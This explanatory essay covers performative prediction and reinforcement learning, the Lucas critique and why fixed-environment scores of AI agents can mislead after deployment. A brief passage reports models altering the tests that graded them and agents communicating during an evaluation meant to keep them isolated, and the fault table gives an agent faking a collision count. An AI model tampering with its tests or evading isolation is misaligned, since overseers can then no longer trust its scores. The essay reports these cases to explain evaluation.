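# Whether Trained AI Agents Change the Environments Their Evaluations Hold Fixed

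## Policies, environments and what an evaluation holds fixed

A trained AI agent is a program that has learned, from examples or by trial and error, which action to take in which situation, such as what price to post, when to brake or which link to click. Developers usually score such an agent in a setting that does not react to it, such as a fixed list of tasks, a simulator or a record of past events. After release, people, firms and other programs may change what they do because the agent is there, and copies of the agent may interfere with one another. The agent is then no longer working in the conditions under which it was scored. Economists debated a version of this problem in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have since developed their own mathematical formulation of it.

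### Two roads

The effect can occur with just two roads. Suppose roads A and B both connect a suburb to a city, and the trip on each takes 20 + 80x minutes, where x is the share of all drivers on that road. Yesterday 60% of drivers used A, where the trip took 68 minutes, and the other 40% used B, where it took 52. A developer tests a routing agent on yesterday's log. The agent picks B, which appears from the log to save 16 minutes over A, and that figure is correct for a single driver.

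Now suppose a share a of the drivers on each road adopts the agent, while everybody else drives as before. Road B then carries 0.4 + 0.6a of the traffic and takes 52 + 48a minutes. Road A carries 0.6 − 0.6a and takes 68 − 48a minutes. Road B is therefore faster by 16 − 96a minutes, which falls to zero at a = 1/6.

| Adoption share a | Minutes on B (the agent's choice) | Minutes on A | Average over all drivers |
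| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52 | 68 | 61.6 |
| 1/6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 68 | 52 | 61.6 |
| 1/2 | 76 | 44 | 66.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 (empty) | 100 |

The agent is the same in every row. A few adopters lower the average travel time by taking traffic off the crowded road, and at a = 1/6 the average falls to 60 minutes, the lowest that any split of the drivers can give. Beyond a = 1/3, the average driver is worse off than before the agent existed. At full adoption, everyone spends 100 minutes on B while the other road is empty.

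When a is below 1/6, the log overstates the saving but still identifies the quicker road, which may be all a developer needs to know. The error is worse when a is above 1/6, because the road that looks quicker in the log is actually slower. Using a more recent log does not fix this. After a day of full adoption, the log shows A empty with a travel time of 20 minutes, so the retested agent picks A, and the next day everyone takes A and spends 100 minutes on it.

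The example is crude because the agent never looks at today's traffic and the drivers without it never change their habits. If everyone could switch freely, the roads would be in equilibrium only when neither was quicker. Experimenters have since used language models in place of the drivers.

### The two scores

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, a *state* s describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict what comes next. A *policy* π is the rule by which an agent chooses an action u in each state, possibly at random; a trained agent is a learned policy. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, u) is the probability that taking action u in state s leads to state s′, and the *reward* R(s, u) is the number the agent receives for that action. The *environment* is everything that determines P and R, including other people and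 their software. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, P, R and γ.

The usual score of a policy is its expected return:

J(π; P, R) = E[ R(s₀, u₀) + γR(s₁, u₁) + γ²R(s₂, u₂) + … ]

This is the *fixed-environment score*, in which π chooses the actions, P determines the state transitions, and neither P nor R depends on π. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the convergence guarantees of the standard learning algorithms assume this independence, as does testing a policy on historical data.

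If others respond to the policy, its release replaces P and R with P_π and R_π. The *deployment score* is J(π; P_π, R_π), where the policy both picks the actions and affects the conditions it meets. Trivedi and colleagues define the "train-test-deploy gap" as the shortfall between the two scores. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, writes M(π) for the decision process that results from deploying π, and gives traffic routing as one example. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats ordinary reinforcement learning theory as the special case in which P_π and R_π are the same for every policy.

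The two-road example has one state, one decision, and a reward equal to minus the minutes spent. The policy "take B" scores −52 in the fixed environment and −(52 + 48a) in deployment, where a is the adoption share, so the gap is 48a minutes. The notation R_π doesn't show this dependence on a. R_π is practically the same as R when one car runs the policy, but not when a whole city does. A deployment score therefore means little without the adoption share and, where people adapt slowly, the date.

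Environments also change for reasons other than the policy. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (Castañeda and Guerrero, 2019) separates three sources of instability in economic relationships: external shocks, such as a natural disaster; internal upheavals, such as a financial crisis; and changes in behaviour that the policy itself causes. Only changes that the policy causes count as an *environment response*. If a landslide closes road A, the old score is wrong, but the agent did not cause the closure, and collecting a new log would correct the score.

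### What benchmarks, simulators, logs and live trials hold fixed

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Trivedi and colleagues observe that it does not respond when the system being tested improves. Tests of web agents, programs that operate websites on a user's behalf, show why developers want benchmarks to stay fixed. Some of these tests run on saved copies of pages or on self-contained imitation sites, and others run on the live web. The live web keeps changing, and *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a well-known benchmark, had expired within a year. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), results also vary with the place and time of a run and with temporary changes on the servers, so two agents may score differently for reasons unrelated to either. Saved copies remove this problem but have a drawback. Matching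 an agent's steps against a recorded sequence is reproducible, but *WebPageBench* (2026) notes that it grades the path instead of the outcome.

*TimeWarp* (2026) lists anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs among the reasons for avoiding the live web, and expects them to become more restrictive. Unlike outdated pages, which are a form of drift, CAPTCHAs exist because automated visitors came, so they are an environment response in the strict sense. Freezing the web to make an evaluation repeatable removes both the drift and this response.

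Simulators let the tested agent's actions have consequences, but researchers still have to decide what everyone else does. The simplest choice in driving research is log replay, in which the tested car moves freely while every other car repeats its recorded path. If the tested car brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may drive straight through it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) deliberately collects such cases, choosing departures from the log that would cause a collision or near-collision unless the others reacted. Replay does have the advantage of providing a right answer to compare with. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) explain this in *DriveMLP*, where they train the car by rewarding it for staying close to the path a human expert took. If the surrounding traffic reacted, that path would no longer be a valid reference, because the expert drove it in different traffic.

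The same work reports scores for five planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in replayed and in reactive traffic. On one standard test set, a planner called PLUTO, without its refinement step, came first in replayed traffic with 89.90 and last in reactive traffic with 78.62. DriveMLP rose from fourth in replayed traffic with 86.38 to first in reactive traffic with 87.06. So the choice of what to hold fixed can change the ranking as well as lower the scores. But the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to reaction, because the reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets acceleration from a desired speed and the gap to the car ahead, and replacing recorded humans with a formula changes the traffic in other ways too. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, object that such cars respond only to the vehicle in front and behave rigidly at junctions,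 and they substitute drivers learned from human data. Even these learned drivers react in a fixed way. They can brake for the tested car, but they will not learn over a month that cars of this make always give way, and they meet only one such car at a time.

Evaluating an agent on historical logs holds more fixed than evaluating it in a simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a pricing agent for Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace. Before the agent set any real prices, engineers scored it on past transactions held out of its training. They counted a recorded reward only when the recorded price was close to the one the agent would have charged. This avoided the risk of losing money on badly priced products in a live shop. But the method can only evaluate prices close to ones already charged, and the shoppers and competitors in the logs were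 responding to the old pricing.

A live trial runs in the real environment, but its scale and duration are fixed. Rawat describes a trial in which the ride-hailing company DiDi alternated every three hours between its existing system for matching drivers to passengers and a learned one, for two weeks in five cities. Driver income rose by 1.342%. Because the learned system handled dispatch for hours at a stretch, the trial could detect drivers crowding into the same districts. But two weeks is a short time for drivers to rearrange their working hours or for a rival company to change its fares, and any gradual change in drivers' behavior would also have affected the periods when the old system was running.

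### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict what would happen if a government changed its taxes or accepted more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that governments could learn nothing useful about the consequences of such policies from these simulations.

"Policy" in that title means a rule that a government sets, such as a tax schedule, whereas in reinforcement learning it means an agent's own decision rule. Economists use "policy evaluation" to mean studying how people respond when a rule changes. In reinforcement learning, it means computing the expected return from following a policy π, which, in Rawat's words, "usually holds the environment fixed". The argument carries over to reinforcement learning if the trained agent takes the government's place and the environment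 takes the public's.

The models had the form yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ). The state of the economy next period, yₜ₊₁, depends on its current state yₜ, the government's choices xₜ, chance εₜ, and parameters θ that economists estimated and then treated as constant. But θ summarises how people save, invest and set prices, which depends partly on what they expect the government to do. If λ stands for the government's rule, the parameters are θ(λ), and economists can use data collected under one rule to estimate θ only for that rule. Lucas thought they could still hope to estimate how θ varies with λ where a government follows a stable rule that people understand.

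A tax credit on new machinery shows how large the error can be. Earlier estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had treated the credit as permanent. But governments use such credits to fight recessions, so firms expect them to end and have a strong reason to buy machines before they return to full price. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, with capital costing 14% and machines losing 15% of their value each year. It was about 4.5 times as large as the permanent-credit assumption implies. This assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and slower adjustment would probably reduce the figure. Adaptation here makes the credit more effective than the fixed model predicts, so a deployment score can be higher than the fixed-environment score as well as lower.

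Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but this success did not show that they could be used to compare rules. Past records can show higher inflation steadily accompanying higher output, because sellers who see an unexpected price rise produce more. A government that raises inflation permanently gets no lasting gain in output, because sellers come to expect the higher inflation. Similarly, yesterday's traffic log may predict tomorrow's traffic very well until drivers begin to act on it.

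The mechanism differs somewhat from the one on the two roads, where the drivers without the agent never adapted and the agent's own copies caused all the damage. In the economic case, one government acts and everybody else adjusts. People can adjust without the careful forecasting that Lucas had in mind. Castañeda and Guerrero describe how a fuel tax might also change people's tastes, or set off a boycott that spreads from person to person.

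Economists still use fixed relationships to compare policies, within limits. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study a central bank that sets interest rates by surprising the public each period while the public continues to expect the old rule. They consider this method sensible for modest changes over short periods, but the Lucas critique applies when the intervention is large or long, because people eventually notice the pattern. Their own application, to American interest rates in 2006 and 2007, called for large surprises several quarters in a row, which they concede makes it less credible that the public would keep expecting the old rule. They also cite recent methods that are robust to the critique for a large class of linear models, provided that researchers can identify how the economy responded to several distinct kinds of policy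 shock.

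## Acting within an environment and changing its rules

When a central bank raises interest rates, loans become more expensive and spending falls over the next few quarters. This changes the state of the economy but not the parameters θ in Lucas's equation. If people come to expect a new rule from the bank, θ changes too. A trained agent also changes the state all the time, which a Markov decision process already describes. An environment response requires a change in the transition probabilities P or the reward function R.

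Developers rarely observe P and R directly. They see a good score before release and worse results afterwards, and at least five faults can produce that pattern.

| Fault | Example with a self-driving car | Do P and R depend on the policy? | What would correct the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent moves the state and the test ignores it | The car steers slightly left in every frame of a recording but never reaches the kerb, because each frame comes from the human driver's position | No | A simulator in which actions have consequences |
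| Deployment changes the rules | Other drivers learn that these cars always give way, and start cutting in | Yes | Measurements after others have adapted, or a model of how they adapt |
| The world drifts | A landslide closes a road | No, they change for other reasons | Newer data |
| The log lacks the states that the new policy visits | A cautious car opens up long gaps that the recorded drivers never left | No | A log of more varied driving |
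| The agent tampers with the test | The collision count is false because the agent altered it | No | A more secure test |

The last column shows the main reason to distinguish these faults. A developer who mistakes an environment response for drift will keep collecting newer logs, which did not help in the case of the two roads.

Drift and response are hard to separate because they tend to happen together. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives medical examples of both. An ageing population changes the patients a hospital sees, whatever software it uses. A program that sorts patients by urgency may change who arrives and when, although the link between symptoms and illnesses stays the same. A program that predicts which discharged patients will return can change the relationship it learned, because a warning may prompt staff to intervene early. If the intervention works, the patient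 stays well and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both causes into one formula. At time t the data follow the mixture

(1 − wₜ) D(m) + wₜ Qₜ

where D(m) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model m, Qₜ is a distribution that changes for outside reasons, and the weight wₜ lies between 0 and 1. With wₜ = 1 there is only drift, and with wₜ = 0 there is only response. A comparison of the data before and after a release shows the mixture and not its parts, so an evaluator who wants to know wₜ needs something more, such as a similar city where nobody deployed the model. Much of the existing theory covers only one part. As Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, point out, work on changing environments usually assumes that the changes do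 not depend on the policy, and work on learning from logs assumes that the policy does not affect the environment at all.

Tampering is a separate problem because it makes a score wrong even for the conditions of the test, whether or not anyone outside the test reacts to the agent. The 16-minute saving on the two roads, by contrast, was correct for a single driver. NIST, the American standards agency, noted in 2025 that evaluators had caught models altering the tests that graded them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated during an evaluation whose designers meant to isolate them from one another.

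### A market with fixed rules that seems to respond

Missing states are the fault that most resembles an environment response. Rawat built a simulated market with only this fault and a known true ranking of pricing policies, to test how well past data can recover that ranking.

A firm offers a product to forty shoppers, one after another. The base price is 1, the product costs the firm 0.30, and for each shopper the firm picks one of six discounts d between zero and 25%. The state consists of eight numbers describing the shopper, the position t in the queue, and a *reference discount* r, which stands for the discount that the market has come to expect. A shopper buys with probability

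σ( 1 − k(1 − d) + 2.5 ρ(d − r) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and k is the shopper's sensitivity to price. The function ρ leaves positive numbers as they are and multiplies negative ones by 1.5, so that a disappointing discount puts shoppers off more than a generous one attracts them. After each offer the reference discount moves to the running average of the discounts so far:

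rₜ₊₁ = (t rₜ + dₜ) / (t + 1)

When shoppers expect no discount, one of middling sensitivity (k = 1.5) buys at full price with probability 0.38. The firm makes 0.70 on a sale, so its average profit per shopper is 0.26. A 25% discount raises the probability of a sale to 0.62 and the average profit to 0.28. But if the firm keeps offering 25% off, shoppers come to expect it. The same discount then earns only 0.21 on average, and returning to full price would earn 0.13. A firm that maximises its profit on each shopper in turn therefore gradually reduces what it can earn from later ones.

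Rawat compared six policies: full price, a constant 5% discount, a constant 10% discount, a short-sighted rule that maximises immediate profit, random discounts, and a policy learned from logged data. Each of the fixed rules also picks a random discount 30% of the time. Full price had the highest true value, 3.95 over the forty shoppers, and the short-sighted rule had the lowest, 3.61. The task was to recover the policies' ranking by true value from a log alone.

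There were three kinds of log, each with 500 sequences of forty shoppers. In the randomised log, the firm chose every discount at random, as in a well-run experiment. In the incumbent log, it followed the short-sighted rule but chose at random 30% of the time. In the mixed log, it followed one of seven past policies in each sequence (the six constant discounts and the short-sighted rule), again with some randomness. The mixed log resembles the data a company accumulates as its pricing changes over the years.

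The results below are for fitted-Q evaluation, a method that trains a neural network on the log to predict the total future reward from each state and action. Rank correlation is 1 when the estimated order of the policies is exactly right and about 0 when it is no better than chance. Regret is the value the firm loses by adopting the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

| Log | Rank correlation | Regret | Share of the best policy's visits below the log's usual range of r |
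| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised | −0.04 | 0.21 | 75% |
| Incumbent | −0.33 | 0.25 | 90% |
| Mixed past policies | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0% |

The gap between the best and worst policies is 0.34, so a policy with a regret of 0.21 misses about three fifths of the possible gain.

Although randomising is the standard remedy for misleading data, the randomised log does badly because it contains every discount but few of the low reference discounts that the best policy produces. The average of many random discounts is close to 12.5%, so the reference discount usually stays near that level, whereas a firm that mostly charges full price brings it down to about 4%. Three quarters of the states that the best policy visits have a reference discount below the first percentile of the randomised log. The network has to extrapolate to those states, and it undervalues full price by 0.23 on average and overvalues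 the short-sighted rule by 0.19. Together these errors exceed the true gap between the two policies, so the worst policy is ranked above the best. The mixed log contains long runs of each constant discount, including zero, and with it the error for full price falls to 0.03.

The improvement depends on the method as well as the log. Importance sampling avoids guessing about unfamiliar states by giving more weight to the logged sequences that the candidate policy was more likely to produce. Over forty decisions, nearly all the weight falls on a few sequences, and for most candidates the 500 sequences in the randomised log have an effective sample size of only about two. Even with the mixed log, this method's rank correlation was 0.03, and a hybrid of the two methods reached 0.42. These are averages over ten runs in one artificial market, so the exact figures matter less than the reason for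 the failure.

P and R do not change in this example, although to the firm it looks like the Lucas critique because customers grow used to discounts, demand weakens, and an estimate from old data recommends the wrong policy. The two formulas above are the same for all six policies and all three logs, so a shopper facing a given discount and a given reference discount buys with the same probability whichever policy set the earlier prices. A firm could check for this in real data by looking for occasions when two past policies arrived at the same state and offered the same discount. If sales differed by more than chance would explain, then either the rules had changed or the description of the state had left something out.

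### Putting the other actors into the state

Suppose the firm had never thought of reference discounts and recorded only the shopper and the price. It would find that a middling shopper buys at full price with probability 0.38 in a market that has always charged full price, but with probability 0.19 in a market that has been offering 25% off. The same action in the same recorded state would have different results depending on the firm's policy, which is the definition of an environment response. Adding r to the state makes the rules fixed again.

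A sceptic could say that any change in the environment's rules can be treated as a change in its state. If rivals change their prices because of the agent, the state should include their current pricing policies and the rules by which they revise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning then already covers the change.

The mathematics supports the sceptic. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual situation in a game with several agents. The rules of the game may be fixed, but the transition probabilities that any one agent faces depend on what the others do, so they shift whenever the others change their policies. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, remove the shift by including the others' learning in the description. Let φ stand for the other agents' current policies, v for their actions,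 and U for the rule by which they update φ after each step. The probability of the next state and the next φ together is then

P̄(s′, φ′ | s, φ, u) = Σᵥ π_φ(v | s) · P(s′ | s, u, v) · U(φ′ | φ, s, u, v, s′)

The right-hand side depends on the tested agent's action u but not on its policy π. So P̄ is a fixed transition rule on a larger state, and a score computed with it would include everyone's adaptation. Kim and colleagues use this to train agents to maximize their long-run average reward, after the others have settled down. A proof in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) takes the same step with simpler opponents, treating all the other learners as part of the environment to get a single-agent problem.

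Even in theory, there is an exception. The formula requires others to react only to what the agent does, but sometimes they react to what they know about its policy. A rival might read a description of a pricing agent and cut its own prices before the agent has made an offer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises earlier results by Bell and colleagues on Newcomb-like decision processes, where rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. In these cases, methods that learn the value of each action can settle only on a policy whose actions still look best once everything has adjusted to that policy, which may not be the policy that earns the most. One could add the policy π to the state, but each policy would then have its own set of states, and the agent could learn nothing about one policy from experience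 with another without further assumptions.

The more common difficulty is that nobody knows U. On the two roads, suppose that half of the drivers adopt the routing agent, which sends them all down road B. If the other drivers keep to their habits, the trip on B takes 76 minutes. If those who normally use B move to A instead, traffic splits evenly and the trip takes 60 minutes on either road. The same agent's deployment score is −76 in the first case and −60 in the second. Yesterday's log, which gave 52 minutes for B, is consistent with both cases because it covers a single day on which drivers had no agent to react to. Even after enlarging the state, the evaluator still has to work out how the environment will respond in order to specify U.

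According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of models that influence what they predict, data collected under the current model generally contain no information about how a different model would perform once deployed. If a hospital program has always given the same warning to the same kind of patient, for example, researchers cannot use the records to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of being that kind of patient. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) tries to learn how predictions influence outcomes by including past predictions among the inputs that explain the outcome, but this requires extra assumptions. Kim and colleagues estimate opponents' update rules from interaction, which works in a simulated game but requires opponents who are already adapting to the agent.

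Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why the sceptic's suggestion of predicting everybody's adaptation will fail. Large deployments create situations that have never existed before, so past data do not include them. People may adapt to the prediction itself. And there are too many possible combinations of beliefs, goals and procedures to model, while the usual shortcut of treating the others as a fixed part of the environment repeats the original mistake.

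These reasons are not equally strong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a prediction can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose a traffic service publishes a forecast f of the share of drivers who will take road B, and the share who do is 0.8 − 0.6f, because some drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. If the service forecasts yesterday's share, 0.4, the actual share will be 0.56, but a forecast of 0.5 will be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome is a share between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, the result is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, which must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. But the service can calculate the correct forecast in advance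 only if it knows the formula, so this argument too requires knowing how people respond.

The argument from the number of combinations is stronger for some markets than for others. In Rawat's market, the single number r summarises all the shoppers' expectations, and a real market might allow something nearly as simple. Novelty is the more serious problem, though a company that has used many different pricing rules on the same customers has seen some of their responses. The evaluator has much less evidence when the agent is the first of its kind or when its adoption share will be far larger than any in the records. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that open societies would not accept one system predicting and steering everybody, but that objection is about whether anyone should act on such predictions, not whether the score would be accurate.

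### Where the modeller draws the boundary

Both sides of this dispute can describe the same facts correctly, because whether an environment is "fixed" depends on what the modeller counts as the state and what as the rules. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the choice matters even when no other people are involved. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it, and the modeller can treat this step as part of either the agent or the environment.

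Jiang's smallest example has two equally common situations and only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program cannot distinguish the situations and predicts 0.5 every time. If the modeller treats this limitation as part of the agent, there are two states, and the prediction is wrong in both. If the modeller treats it as part of the environment, there is one state that gives a reward of 1 half of the time, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second, although the program behaves the same way and receives an average of 0.5 under both.

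The modeller has the same freedom when modelling other people. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that introduced the term to machine learning, treats reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. An agent that changes the state also changes the data it will later see. Someone who only forecasts those data would count this as a response to deployment, while someone who writes down the full Markov decision process would see fixed rules.

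A modeller can count the other drivers' habits as part of the state or part of the rules without changing the error in a score. Under either choice, with half of the drivers using the routing agent, the trip on B takes 76 minutes or 60 minutes depending on what the other drivers do. The choice does determine which facts the evaluator needs. If the state contains only today's traffic, the evaluator needs transition probabilities from a world in which the agent is already on the road. If it also contains the other drivers' habits, the evaluator needs to know how those habits change. A statement that an agent was tested in a fixed environment therefore has a definite meaning only when it comes with a list of what the state included and whose behaviour the test assumed would stay the same.

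## Environments that depend on the deployed policy

An evaluator who cannot describe how each customer or driver adapts can treat all their reactions together as one unknown function that maps a policy to the environment that results from deploying it. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt built their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* on such a function, and later researchers extended the idea to reinforcement learning.

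### An agent that tires its customers

Suppose a marketing agent sends each customer x messages a month. Each message earns m − x cents, where m measures how attentive customers are, so every extra message reduces what each of the others earns by one cent. The agent's score is therefore x(m − x). In the records from before its release, m = 12. The best choice for any fixed m is x = m/2, so the agent learns to send 6 messages, with a predicted score of 36.

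Customers then pay less attention the more messages they get, so m = 12 − x. At 6 messages, m falls to 6 and the agent earns 6 × (6 − 6) = 0. The developer collects new data, retrains, and deploys again.

| Round | m in the training data | x chosen | Predicted score | m after deployment | Deployment score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
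| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 8.25 | 16.88 |
| Limit | 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 |

Retraining settles at x = 4, because customers then have m = 8, and the best choice for m = 8 is 4 again. A developer who knew how customers respond would instead maximise x(12 − x − x), choose x = 3 and earn 18. The second round happens to reach x = 3, but the next moves to 4.5 because 4.5 messages look better in data where m = 9.

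### Stability and optimality

In general, let x stand for all the numbers that define a model, z for a data point, and ℓ(z; x) for the model's loss, which here is the score with its sign reversed. As in Lee and Zrnic's formula, where the model was called m, D(x) is the distribution of data that results from deploying x. The loss of a model x on data that an earlier model y brought about is

E[ ℓ(z; x) ], with z drawn from D(y)

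Training lowers this number by changing x while y stays fixed. Deployment then sets y equal to x, which gives the *performative risk* PR(x), the deployment score with its sign reversed. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, when those data are held fixed. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. In the example, the stable model is x = 4 and the optimal model is x = 3.

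ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* explains the difference by splitting the slope of the performative risk into two parts. One is the effect of changing the model on fixed data, and the other is the effect that comes through the data. For the marketing agent, the slope of the deployment score is

(m − 2x) − x

where the last term is the attention lost on all x messages when the agent sends slightly more. At x = 4 the first part is zero, so retraining stops, although the whole slope is −4 and sending fewer messages would pay. At x = 3 the two parts are 3 and −3. Retraining uses only the first part, so it moves away from the optimum.

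### When retraining converges

If customers react more or less strongly, so that m = 12 − bx, each retraining gives

xₜ₊₁ = (12 − b xₜ) / 2

and multiplies the distance from the stable point by −b/2. The sequence converges if b is below 2. At b = 2 it runs 0, 6, 0, 6 forever. Above 2, even a small distance from the stable point grows until the agent alternates between 0 and 6 messages, since it cannot send fewer than none.

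The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants to cover many other models. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. The *strong convexity* μ is the least curvature of the loss, so moving the model by one unit changes the slope by at least μ.

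Suppose two deployed models differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. The retrained model has to make up that difference by moving, and because every unit of movement changes the slope by at least μ, it moves by at most εβ/μ. If this is less than 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and they all end up at the same stable point. The condition is therefore

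ε < μ/β

For the marketing agent, ε = b. The loss is x² − mx and its slope is 2x − m, so μ = 2 and β = 1, and the theorem gives exactly b < 2.

Each assumption rules out a different failure. A spam filter shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose customers' attention, m, stays at its full value of 12 when the agent sends up to 4 messages, but above 4 a filter hides many of them and m drops to 6. The agent tested at m = 12 sends 6 messages and triggers the filter. Retrained at m = 6, it sends 3, the filter switches off, and the agent goes back to sending 6. No stable policy exists, although sending exactly 4 messages is optimal and earns 32.

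Smoothness rules out a similar jump in the payoff. Suppose attention declines gradually, as 12 − x, but an advertiser pays 12 cents when attention is at least 8 and 6 cents when it is lower. The agent then goes through the same cycle.

Without curvature in the score, even a tiny response from the environment can prevent convergence. Suppose the score is x(m − 11.95), where x is the number of messages sent, at most 10, and m = 12 − 0.01x. At m = 12 every message raises the score, so the agent sends 10. That lowers m to 11.9, where every message reduces the score, so the agent sends none. Then m returns to 12 and the cycle repeats.

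A *no-regret* algorithm does about as well over time, on average, as the best single choice would have done on the same data. Farina and Perdomo prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that such algorithms reach a generalised form of stability however people respond. In the spam filter example, if a learner adjusts x in small steps, x would hover around 4, spending a third of the time just below the threshold and two thirds just above it. The average m is then 8, for which 4 is the best fixed choice. But the learner scores about 16, half of what it would score by stopping at 4.

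### How good a stable policy is

With m = 12 − bx, the stable policy earns 144/(2 + b)² and the optimal one earns 36/(1 + b). The stable policy earns 99.8% of the optimum at b = 0.1, 89% at b = 1, and about 75% as b approaches 2. So even when retraining converges, the stable policy can fall well short of the optimum.

That isn't so when the environment rewards intensity. Suppose the agent runs a news service that people read only if it carries a lot of news, so that m = 1.5x, with x at most 10. The best choice for a fixed m is still m/2, or 0.75x, so each retraining cuts x by a quarter. Starting from x = 10, the score falls from 50 to 28 to 16 and approaches zero. The deployment score is 0.5x², so the stable policy, x = 0, is the worst one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative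 risk whenever ε lies between μ/2β and μ/β. For the news service, those limits are 1 and 2, and ε is 1.5.

At x = 0 the developer's prediction is also perfectly accurate, since the agent is predicted to earn nothing and earns nothing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can pass a demanding statistical test against the outcomes it causes and still have the greatest possible performative risk. So if the test and deployment scores agree, the test was accurate, but the policy may still be bad.

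Developers still have reasons to want stability. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) presents it as a way to end the cycle of replacing a model whenever its data change. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a stable model is easier to certify and that the main methods for finding one require only retraining. A developer can check whether x = 4 is stable using data from one deployment, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other choice would have affected m.

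### Policies that act over many steps

In the marketing example, the agent makes one decision and the data consist of one number. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework to agents that act over many steps. In this setting, a policy π is performatively stable if it is optimal for the transitions P_π and rewards R_π that result from deploying it.

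They use an example with one state and two actions to show that a stable policy may not be optimal here either. If the policy picks the first action with probability p, the first action earns ½ − εp and the second earns ½ + εp. The second is better whenever p is above zero, so retraining drives p to zero, where both actions earn ½. But the best policy picks the first action a quarter of the time and earns ½ + ε/8 on average, because picking the first action raises the reward for the second.

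With many states, even the existence of a stable policy is hard to prove. The usual proof requires that a mixture of two optimal policies be optimal too, and it may not be. Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, u), the expected number of times the agent takes action u in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. This has two useful properties. The expected return is simply the sum of d(s, u) R(s, u) over all states and actions, and dividing d(s, u) by the total for state s gives back the probability of choosing u there. The numbers must also satisfy a balance condition:

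Σᵤ d(s, u) = ρ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, u) P(s | s′, u)

with the second sum over all previous states s′ and actions u. Visits to s equal the chance ρ(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. For fixed P and R, a mixture of two optimal occupancy measures is again optimal, and a standard fixed-point theorem then shows that a stable one exists, provided that P and R change smoothly with d.

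That does not make retraining converge. The return is linear in d, so it has no curvature, and a tiny change in rewards can make the agent switch to a completely different policy, as in the example with 11.95. Mandal and colleagues add curvature through *regularisation*, subtracting a penalty, (λ/2) Σ d(s, u)², that favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. When P changes, the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the balance condition also changes, a difficulty that does not arise in prediction. The proof avoids this by using the dual problem, an equivalent form of the optimisation whose constraints stay the same.

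Their main theorem is that retraining with the penalty converges to a stable policy if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

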